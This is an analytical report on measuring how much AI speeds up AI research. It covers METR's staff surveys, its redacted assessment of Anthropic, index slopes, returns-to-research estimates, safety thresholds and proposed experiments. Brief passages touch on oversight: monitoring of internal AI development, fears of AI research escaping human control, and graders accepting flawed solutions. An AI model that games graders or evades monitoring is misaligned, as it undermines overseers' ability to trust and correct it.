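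METR then tried to improve the questions by asking about speed and value separately. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers how long the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful their work had become (value). The median answer for speed was 3 times. For value, it was the 1.4 to 2 times mentioned earlier, depending on how the question was worded.

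People can work much faster with AI but produce little more value if they do more of the tasks that AI speeds up most. In METR's example, someone spends a tenth of the working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. The week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI, so the worker may report a speedup of almost four times. But if the website hardly matters, AI has barely changed the value of the week's work.

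The value answers may be too high as well. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents reported gains of at least tenfold on two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample was also unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

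METR advises AI companies to ask about value, and to ask managers or productivity researchers instead of the people who do the work. OpenAI's question about trading away compute or headcount partly fits this advice, because it makes staff weigh the agents against things their team needs. METR also suggested actually taking AI tools away from some respondents for a month. An employee who might lose the tools would have more reason to think about the answer.

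### Who gains from which number?

AI companies have reasons to make their progress look fast. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic competing for the highest score on METR's time-horizon chart, which Wall Street investors study closely. OpenAI also had a public deadline, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that it would have an intern-level AI researcher by September 2026. In September 2026 OpenAI declared that it had succeeded, using its own definition and measurements. The definition includes tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, but in October agents working alone still failed at about two thirds of the tasks of four to eight hours. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim because the definition allows for human direction, but under a stricter definition OpenAI would have missed the deadline.

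A company's safety rules can give it a reason to understate its acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Zvi, thinks the company has probably crossed it already. METR had earlier criticised an Anthropic risk report, partly because it thought the report overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

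How much a given productivity uplift accelerates progress depends on the assumed relationship between labour and progress. Anthropic found it plausible that many of its technical staff did their core work several times faster with AI. It also estimated that doubling overall progress through such uplift would take roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a labour speedup of about 40-fold, and guesses that about 5-fold would be enough. If progress rises as a fixed power of labour, the 40-fold figure implies an exponent of 0.19 and the 5-fold figure one of 0.43. A fourfold uplift would then make progress 1.3 times as fast under the first exponent and 1.8 times under the second. Both exponents rest on judgement, and the lower one, from Anthropic's estimate, puts the company further from its threshold.

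It is often hard to tell which way a company's interests would bias what it publishes. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the index came out within a week of an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broader slowdown. A high automation share supported that case, and it may also have impressed investors. OpenAI's decision to give automation little credit for its pretraining gains plays down the company's most marketable claim, but it may also reassure people who fear that AI research is escaping human control.

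Competition affects what companies publish, because a company that publishes alone helps its rivals and learns nothing about them in return. Pachocki wrote that releasing the log-perplexity figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Naam complains that Anthropic has released less detailed data on real tasks than OpenAI, even though Anthropic expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Anthropic has said that other companies could publish measurements comparable to its index, and OpenAI wants the law to require all of them to report such indicators.

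## What did outside evaluators find inside Anthropic?

In August 2026 Anthropic gave METR what METR called unprecedented access to many of its internal records. In its assessment, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. The assessment comes closer than any earlier study to testing whether company data could settle the forecasts, because METR saw figures that outside researchers have had to guess. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR's main conclusions don't include an estimate of r.

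### Eleven weeks of access

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, with staff time equal to about two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and received most of the data it asked for. METR's own list, which Zvi reproduces, includes:

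- benchmark scores of unreleased models
- past gains in algorithmic efficiency, in both pretraining and reinforcement learning
- training compute in many areas
- headcount, and which staff were behind which advances
- spending on running AI agents over time
- staff surveys and counts of code

Two Anthropic researchers who work on measuring acceleration met METR often and did some of the analysis. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them.

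METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR kept the right to disclose that information had been removed and whether a finding depended on it. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers cannot calculate the returns to research without the estimates of algorithmic progress. Even the full text might not end the argument, since METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about them.

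METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's future access to companies.

### Twice the old rate

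METR's main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) puts the later trend on METR's graph at 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

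The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across its alternative analyses, and METR said most of them fit the data about equally well.

These assumptions matter because a capability index has no natural unit. Suppose one model raises the pass rate on a set of tasks from 50% to 60%, and a later one raises it from 90% to 95%. In percentage points, the second gain is half as large as the first. In log-odds, a common scale for test scores, it is 1.8 times as large. The choice of scale can make the same results look like a slowdown or an acceleration. This choice matters most when scores are near the maximum, and Anthropic's newest models are already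 close to it on a growing number of the company's benchmarks.

METR based its overall judgement on the index, the interviews and the redacted evidence. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, meaning those a program or a language model can grade, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. METR was less sure how far the acceleration extends to messier work, such as deciding which research to pursue.

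The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR gave two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case part of the later rise was the scores catching up with the models' actual ability, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Rivals' scores would then be a poor standard of comparison, and 1.9 could still be right. Readers have little basis for choosing between the two explanations without the redacted material.

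METR's result surprised many people who follow the subject, including its own team. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reprints in German the METR report's explanation of why a marked acceleration would be surprising. Research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute, so other inputs would probably have to grow remarkably fast to produce one. Zvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The evaluators had not expected much acceleration, so their change of mind is some evidence that the redacted material is persuasive, though readers cannot tell which part persuaded them.

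### A single jump or a lasting change?

As Zvi argued, Anthropic's public models alone would fit a single jump in early 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared. The case for a lasting change depends on models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR knew them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. METR could place them on the same timeline as the public models by using the date most Anthropic employees got access to each.

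Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the technical document published with its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR got 1.9 because it also included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Adding these models raised the estimate. If the Mythos jump had been a one-off, later models should have returned to the old pace and lowered it.

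dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points away from them, and inferred that each pair came from the same pretrained model. If so, the unreleased models add less new information than the same number of independent models would. The gaps also equal only about three weeks of progress at the recent rate, so the pairs are little help in estimating the slope.

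dprkay then redrew the graph with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope afterwards. This version "matches the data quite well" with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR's evidence counts against a jump alone, as dprkay accepts, but not against a jump followed by a smaller acceleration. The difference matters for forecasts. A jump raises the level of capability once, whereas a steeper slope keeps adding to it every month.

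An unusually large training run could have caused such a jump. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis from before METR's assessment, speculates that Anthropic used about 10^27 arithmetic operations to train Mythos. That is roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend, but it may have been above Anthropic's own. According to leaked information, Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models larger than Opus, previously Anthropic's largest. The analysis predicts that if size explains the jump, progress will slow again as compute returns to its trend.

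METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute than before, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out, but steady growth in compute should raise the index at a steady rate. Compute could have caused the acceleration only if it had grown faster than it used to.

By a rough calculation, such a change would be hard to miss. If each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points, as on Epoch AI's index, an extra 14 points a year would take about three extra doublings a year. Compute that had been growing 4-fold a year would have to grow more than 30-fold. METR had the company's training records and would presumably have noticed. A moderate rise in compute for one large model would be easier to overlook in a yearly trend, but it could explain only part of the extra points.

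METR's statement covers the compute used for training but not for experiments. If Anthropic increased its researchers' supply of chips faster than before, they could have tested more ideas and found improvements sooner without any help from AI. Anthropic's accounts would show whether that supply grew faster.

### The same break at OpenAI

Another objection is that the slope has changed, but for a different reason. After METR's assessment, the writer nostalgebraist compared the companies on Epoch AI's public index in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread. The top score across all companies began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's rate of improvement didn't change this way until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled.

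OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace once. If AI were speeding up its own development, the leading edge might have doubled its pace twice, to four times the original. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same one OpenAI went through a year earlier, when it began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

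This fits the lower figure of 1.4. A baseline that includes OpenAI's models from late 2024 and 2025 already contains one doubling, so Anthropic's later progress looks less remarkable.

80,000 Hours reports a partial answer, which is that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. That argument is reasonable for a single burst of hiring. It is weaker as a reply to nostalgebraist, because OpenAI's faster pace after 2024 also lasted, with a roughly constant slope. A new training method can keep producing gains for years if the company can keep scaling it up.

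METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, so it agrees with nostalgebraist about much of how the acceleration began. They disagree about what has sustained it since. If large-scale reinforcement learning is still the cause, the rate should stay near its new level and eventually fall as the method matures, whereas if AI labour is now the cause, the rate should keep rising as the models improve, unless diminishing returns cancel the effect. One year of data after the break is too little to distinguish these explanations, especially when the choice of scale alone can move the estimate from 1.1 to 2.9.

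### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. This estimate was subjective and very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure of their own. The 80% applies only to the progress beyond the old rate. If the pace was 1.9 times the old rate, the extra was 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. If the pace was 1.4 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3 times.

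Software progress must have sped up by more than this if larger training runs supplied part of the earlier progress and continued at the same pace. The table assumes that software and larger training runs each supplied half of the earlier progress.

| Acceleration on the index | From AI alone | AI's effect on the pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 1.1x | 1.2x |
| 1.4x | 1.3x | 1.6x |
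| 1.9x | 1.7x | 2.4x |
| 2.9x | 2.5x | 4x |

If AI accounts for only half of the acceleration, the 1.9 estimate implies 1.45 from AI alone and 1.9 for software. If the 1.4 estimate is right, AI's contribution is close to the top of the range Greenblatt had expected, but if the figure is 1.9, his forecast was much too low.

METR also thinks AI's share has grown during the year, which is hard to reconcile with a steady rate of 1.9. If AI supplied 0.3 of the extra 0.9 in late 2025 and 0.72 by October 2026, the other causes must have shrunk from 0.6 to 0.18. This could happen if, for example, a new training method gave a large but temporary boost just as the AI tools were improving. Alternatively, the total rate may have risen by too little for the index to show. METR gave signs that some growth rates had recently increased as a reason its estimate might be too low.

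In interviews, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try many more with AI, which is one way AI could have had this effect. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Both could be right about their own teams, but hiring doesn't depend on AI, so if most researchers agreed with the second, that would be hard to reconcile with an AI share of 80%.

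AI was still mostly assisting people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

### The staff polls

Anthropic's employees gave much larger figures for their own work. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

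It is also unclear what the voters meant. Redwood Research had offered a precise definition in April, when Anthropic reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold "serial labor acceleration" means the company would value its AI as much as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, without AI and without tiring. This covers meetings, thinking and writing as well as code. The Redwood author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even 4 times by that measure. Someone who votes for 12 because a script took five minutes instead of an hour is counting only the speedup on that task.

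Uplift is still one of the most important inputs for calculating r. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by u, compute stays the same, and software progress becomes v times as fast. In the growth law with fixed weights, v = u^(aλ), where a is labour's weight, so aλ = ln v / ln u. The table below uses the two readings of the index, in which AI makes software progress 2.4 or 1.6 times as fast.

| Uplift in research labour | Exponent if the index accelerated 1.9x | Exponent if it accelerated 1.4x |
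|---|---|---|
| 12x | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 4x | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 2x | above 1 | 0.71 |

If the polls are right, an enormous increase in labour produced only a moderate acceleration, so labour has a modest effect on progress. If the polls greatly exaggerate the increase, each unit of extra labour achieved more. A sceptic who dismisses the polls but accepts the acceleration must therefore infer a higher exponent, which favours the feedback loop.

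The simple model rules out a twofold uplift combined with a 1.9x acceleration, since neither a nor λ should exceed 1. Anyone who believes METR's central estimate and the fifty-fifty split must accept either that AI has multiplied Anthropic's research labour by more than 2.4, or that something other than AI caused more of the acceleration than METR thinks.

### Why the acceleration does not give r

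Even a reliable exponent would not be enough to calculate r, because it has to be divided by β, which describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. The recent acceleration mostly shows how progress responds to a burst of labour, so to estimate β, researchers have to compare efficiency growth with research input over a longer period. With the exponent of 0.64 and λ set to 1, the disputed estimates of total returns, from 0.37 to 3.6, put r between 0.24 and 2.3.

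METR had records that could narrow this range, including past efficiency gains, headcount and spending on agents. Its public conclusions include none of these records. The published numbers are still consistent with the loop fading once the supply of chips stopped growing.

METR came closest to addressing that question when it looked for bottlenecks. It saw no evidence of significant limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it said it was not confident in its assessment.

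The finding concerns a company that keeps adding chips, and such a company can avoid bottlenecks for a year by buying more of them. The finding is useful for forecasting Anthropic's models in 2027, but it is much weaker evidence about progress on a fixed stock of chips.

The acceleration provides some evidence about how well labour can replace compute. With equal starting weights and a σ of 0.5, the CES ceiling is a twofold speedup. On the 1.9 reading, AI's effect is 2.4, which exceeds that ceiling, so σ would have to be higher. On the 1.4 reading, the effect is 1.6, which is below the ceiling and would take about 4.6 times the labour, within the range that Anthropic's staff have claimed. Davidson's argument that METR's result rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks therefore depends on which reading is right.

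### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has a practical reason to measure how much AI speeds up its work, because its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic plans by then to have made its AI much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. METR has twice reviewed the company's arguments about automated research.

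In the first review, in May 2026, METR assessed Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate. The evidence came partly from a staff survey with few respondents, coarse answer options and questions whose framing METR criticised. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

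Much of Anthropic's evidence was already private at that stage. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's report relied substantially on internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and the survey. METR recommended a larger, more detailed survey and measures that would give earlier warning.

Anthropic published a new risk report in August. According to Brinsa, the company described a large speedup from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer captured further improvement.

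METR also read the private version, which put the acceleration closer to the threshold of 2. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

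The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%. METR's interval for the later index estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the available measurements could not establish with any confidence which side of the threshold the company was on. "Less than 2" may have accurately described Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to 2 and how uncertain it was. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

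METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to trigger precautions before the danger arrives.

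Whether Anthropic has crossed it since then depends partly on what must double. Ajeya Cotra thinks it probably has, which fits a simple reading where the company's total pace must reach twice the old pace. But the policy refers to a speedup caused by AI. If AI supplies 80% of the extra progress, the total must reach 2.25 times the old pace for AI's contribution alone to double it. Benzinga describes the August claim in a third way, comparing the pace of research with what it would be without AI. On that definition, with the same 80% share, the total must reach about 2.7 times the old pace, because other causes have also raised the pace that AI must double.

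| What has to double | Total acceleration needed | Position at 1.9x |
|---|---|---|
| Total pace, against the old rate | 2 | 1.9 |
| AI's contribution, against the old rate | 2.25 | 1.7 |
| Pace with AI, against the present pace without it | 2.7 | 1.6 |

METR's estimate of 1.9 is below all three lines, but its interval includes them. The third definition is the most natural measure of what AI is doing, but it is the hardest to apply because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would be moving today without AI.

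Anthropic's later figures do not settle the matter. Zvi notes that the company estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment. The 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 is a central estimate of acceleration on the index, whatever its cause. The two figures do not form a trend because they measure different quantities and the first is only a minimum.

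The question comes at an awkward time for Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* reported that the company had filed by early June to go public, and in early November it was planning to sell shares later that month. Investors may like to hear that Claude speeds up research, but crossing the threshold would oblige Anthropic to take costly steps to secure and monitor its models.

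Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, replied to METR on the day it published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping others go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands in relation to its policy. Outsiders could compare that analysis with METR's only if Anthropic stated which pace it expects to double and what share of the acceleration it attributes to AI.

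## Would complete internal data settle the question?

METR saw more of one company's records than outsiders usually do, but its view of the bottlenecks still changed several times. An analyst with every record from every AI company would not have to guess headcounts or experiment compute, where most published estimates are weakest. But forecasters also disagree about causes and about kinds of research that nobody has done yet, and records of past work are a limited guide to both.

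### Inputs that grow together

A company that raises money usually spends it on researchers and chips at the same time. If efficiency then rises, even an analyst with perfect accounts can't tell which of the two caused the rise. In the earlier example, the analyst knew every growth rate exactly, and the same history still fitted both an r of 1.76 and an r of 0.30.

Detailed records help when one input changes without the others, for instance because a data centre opens late. But managers don't vary the inputs at random. If they give extra chips to the teams with the most promising ideas, those teams will make more progress, and compute will look more productive than it is.

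Whitfill and Wu faced a similar problem. If researchers became better at using chips, their pay and the compute each of them used could rise together, which would make compute look like an easy substitute for labour. To reduce this bias, Whitfill and Wu used only the differences in pay that followed local wages for skilled workers. The two versions of their model still gave different estimates of σ, 2.77 and 0.13.

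Better data would help choose between those versions. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute is the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of σ. Adding it changed the estimate completely, but they had assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. Real figures would make the test much more informative.

A surge in research creates another difficulty. The ratio of growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues use for total returns is exact only while efficiency grows at a steady rate, which they don't expect to last if AI speeds up research. In general, the growth law gives

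d(ln g)/dt = λ · g_F − β · g

where g is the growth rate of efficiency and g_F is the growth rate of research input. In an invented case, λ and β are both 0.5, so total returns are 1, and efficiency and input have both been tripling every year. Then the company starts running many more agents, and input grows 10x a year. Efficiency rises only about 4.1-fold in the first year, because the growth rate takes time to adjust. Dividing one rate by the other would give total returns of 0.62, far below the true value.

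An analyst with monthly records could avoid the error by fitting λ and β separately, which is easier when input changes suddenly. The analyst would still have to assume that neither exponent changes as AI takes over more of the research.

### Ideas that leak between companies

One company's inputs don't fully account for its outputs, because it also learns from its rivals. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DeepSeek, which came close to OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute, possibly helped by distillation (training one model on another's output). According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, distillation can effectively multiply a small company's compute severalfold, and Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used it illicitly.

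Leaks make comparisons between companies misleading. If one company doubles its research and a rival copies every advance within a few months, efficiency rises about equally fast at both. An analyst comparing them might conclude that research input makes no difference.

Adding the companies together avoids that mistake but leaves only one history to study instead of several. It also addresses a different question. If half of a company's useful ideas come from outside, and outside research grows 1.5x a year while the company's own grows 3x, the research behind its progress grows about 2.1x a year. If efficiency triples each year, total returns are about 1.46.

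That figure applies if all developers automate their research together. If only this company does and outside research stops growing, doubling its own research has half the effect, so its returns are 0.73. Even without accounting for scarce compute, the loop could sustain itself across the industry but fade at a single company, as in Burtsev's simulations. Companies that expected a loop would also have reason to guard their ideas more closely, so past rates of leakage may not last.

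### What counts as better software?

Companies could share every test score and still disagree about how much their software had improved. By one simple measure that Cunningham and colleagues mention, the training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. Anson Ho's best guess for training as a whole is 10x a year, which would be a factor of ten million if it had held for all seven years. Both figures could be right for what they measure, but neither measures how much research AI can do on a given set of chips.

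Ho notes that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability but doesn't make the largest models any more capable. A company that distilled its best model could run more AI researchers on the same chips, but they would be no more capable than the original model.

Some of the difficulty disappears if the analyst follows the whole loop. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of the loop doesn't depend on the scale of the capability index. If the index were rescaled so that each point became two, a doubling of efficiency would add twice as many points, but each point would raise research effort by half as much. The analyst must use the same scale at every step, however, and existing estimates combine text prediction, benchmarks and staff surveys.

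Giving this year's AI and last year's the same chips and the same research problems would be a more direct test. *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI agents that do AI research, allows such comparisons. Each agent has a fixed budget for generating data, training models and evaluating them, and any training run in progress stops when the budget runs out. Researchers can also vary only the budget to see how results grow with resources. Ordinary work logs can't replace such a test, because staff tend to give newer models harder tasks.

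### From partial to full automation

Today's AI systems work alongside people, so company records give little evidence of what AI could do alone. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) defines "AI-human parity" as the point where a company would make about as much research progress using only its AI as using only its human researchers, with no recent AI to help them. The paper guesses that people and AI together might then make progress 10 times as fast as people alone, because they have different strengths. A company could therefore measure a tenfold speedup even if its AI, working alone, was no faster than its human researchers. Its records would show this only if it had let AI run a research programme without people.

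The last tasks to be automated can also matter most. In the earlier example, AI that did 80% of the work let people finish five times as many projects, and at 98% they could finish 50 times as many. Forecasters who agree about everything up to 80% can still disagree by a factor of ten about what comes next. If the share of tasks that need people hardly changed during the period the records cover, those records can't show how quickly it will shrink later.

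Returns may also fall once researchers have found the easy gains. For example, one of the growth spurts described earlier could occur if training consisted of two processes that took 90% and 10% of the compute, and AI kept doubling the efficiency of the larger process but couldn't improve the smaller one. Overall efficiency would rise to 1.8, 3.1 and 4.7 times its starting level after one, two and three doublings, but it could never reach 10 times. The first two gains would look like strong, lasting growth to anyone who saw only overall efficiency.

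Internal data would reveal that ceiling, because a company's compute logs show how much each process uses. But the data can't show how hard it will be to find ideas nobody has looked for yet. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* predicts only weak evidence on this before a takeoff, because current rates of progress reveal little about how hard more advanced ideas will be to find.

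The commenter mentioned earlier, who thought that the loop depends on a mental ability people can hardly increase, was much more sceptical. That ability might be working out theory that would take people a thousand years. Until AI starts to increase it, records of research would be no more useful than data from before COVID-19 were for predicting how fast it would spread. If a model fails to start the loop, that shows only that its own ability is too low, and the next model's might be enough.

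The author agreed that research late in a takeoff may be too different for today's data to help predict it, but expected the early stage to resemble human work closely enough for the data to matter. Companies will also automate more of their research over the next few years, so they should have more relevant data before the work is fully automated.

The author's argument is stronger for low returns than for high ones. Low returns today would make a slow start likely, because the first AI researchers will probably begin with today's methods, but high returns today would not show that growth could continue to superintelligence. If the missing ability the commenter describes takes many years to appear, companies may by then have bought a hundred times as much compute, and the commenter accepts that the result would no longer be clearly software-only.

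### What experiments could add

The most direct way to separate the effects of labour and compute is to give researchers random compute budgets, as Ho and Whitfill propose. A company could also randomise staff numbers. Random assignment removes the bias that arises when managers favour promising teams, so the trial would show how much progress depends on each input. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to estimate σ.

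The trial would need many teams or a deep cut in compute. As a rough calculation, suppose the progress of equally equipped teams typically differs from the average by a factor of about 2.7. To distinguish a labour weight of 0.3 from one of 0.6, a company would need more than 700 teams if it halved the compute of half of them, or about 65 if it cut that half's compute to a tenth. Few companies would accept either, and even a successful trial could mislead. Teams with less compute might borrow results from better-equipped colleagues or switch to problems that need less of it. A short trial would also miss what researchers learn over time about working with less compute.

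Varying AI labour would be cheaper, but outsiders who tried it with public models might measure the agents' weaknesses instead of limits on research. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research problems, found that the agents' results typically stopped improving after about nine hours. The agents spent much of their remaining compute on retries, debugging and repeats of similar experiments. This is probably because agents are bad at keeping track of long tasks, so it doesn't show that a good researcher would have run out of useful experiments.

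*TasteVal* (2026) isolates the choice of experiments from their implementation. An AI researcher decides what to run and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent implements the experiments. Each run is limited to 40 hours on a single H100 chip. The test compares AI systems with human experts, and repeating it with different budgets would show how far good judgement can replace compute. If one researcher needed only 20 hours to reach a score that took another 40, better choices would have saved half the compute. The budget is tiny compared with those for research on leading models, so the result might not apply to that research.

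Companies or academics could also re-run old research, giving a team only the knowledge available before some advance and a tenth of the compute that the discoverers used. This would show whether the original researchers needed all that compute. The main problem is that today's researchers already know the answer, and the training data of recent AI models contains it. Choosing famous advances would also leave out the failed projects that used compute along the way.

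Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether discoveries made on small models work on large ones. Whitfill and Wu's model represents this with a number, x. If researchers can predict a leading model's behaviour from experiments a thousandth of its size, x is 1,000, and a company can run a thousand times as many useful experiments as it could at full size. A constant x does not affect whether the loop accelerates. But if AI researchers get better at extrapolating from small models, x will rise, and scarce compute will hold back progress less than past records suggest. A company would therefore have to repeat the test as its AI improved.

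The test should include ideas that failed on small models. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Ideas that fail at small scale but would work at large scale are harder to notice. For example, training a model to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2. Only organisations with enough compute for a leading training run could do the full test. Even then, an idea that failed at large scale might only have needed more tuning.

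Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much software progress comes from better data. A company that kept its old model designs and datasets could train old designs on new data and new designs on old data, then compare the gains. The main confounder is distillation, since newer datasets may contain text that stronger models wrote.

### Shortages and pauses

Events outside a company's control can sometimes take the place of a trial. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. That opposition presumably had nothing to do with how promising a company's research was. If a cancellation left a company with fewer chips than it had planned, its records could show how much the shortage hurt its research. However, companies can rent chips elsewhere, and they may cut customer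 services before experiments.

Export restrictions on Chinese companies offer a longer test, but a company that learns from American models also benefits from American compute, so an analyst would have to separate original advances from copied ones.

Training pauses are of limited use as natural experiments. OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 had a cause unrelated to research progress, which a natural experiment requires, but they hardly reduced total compute because most of the chips moved to other models. If researchers also lost Astra's help with their own work, the pause reduced labour and compute at the same time, making their effects hard to separate. Any effect on capability would appear months later, mixed with the effects of other changes since the pause. A pause of many months would be more informative, especially if experiments stopped while researchers kept their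 AI agents, or if experiments continued without the agents.

Staggered access to new models may be more practical. If some teams get a model weeks before others, for reasons unrelated to their work, the rollout provides the comparison between old and new models suggested earlier. A company could easily randomize the order by drawing lots.

### Work whose data lie outside the companies

Even if AI research speeds up enormously, the gains may not extend to other work. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI becomes good at what it can practise, and that companies lack the data it would need to practise most jobs. Code is an exception, because the text programmers produce is the work itself. For most other jobs, the available text only describes the work, and Reed compares training on it to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

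Reed doubts that AI could solve this from inside a data centre. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are none. A simulation may reward the wrong behaviour. Reed points out that maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Some information, such as what customers prefer, doesn't exist until people choose. An isolated AI could therefore keep raising its test scores while falling behind on everything else. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

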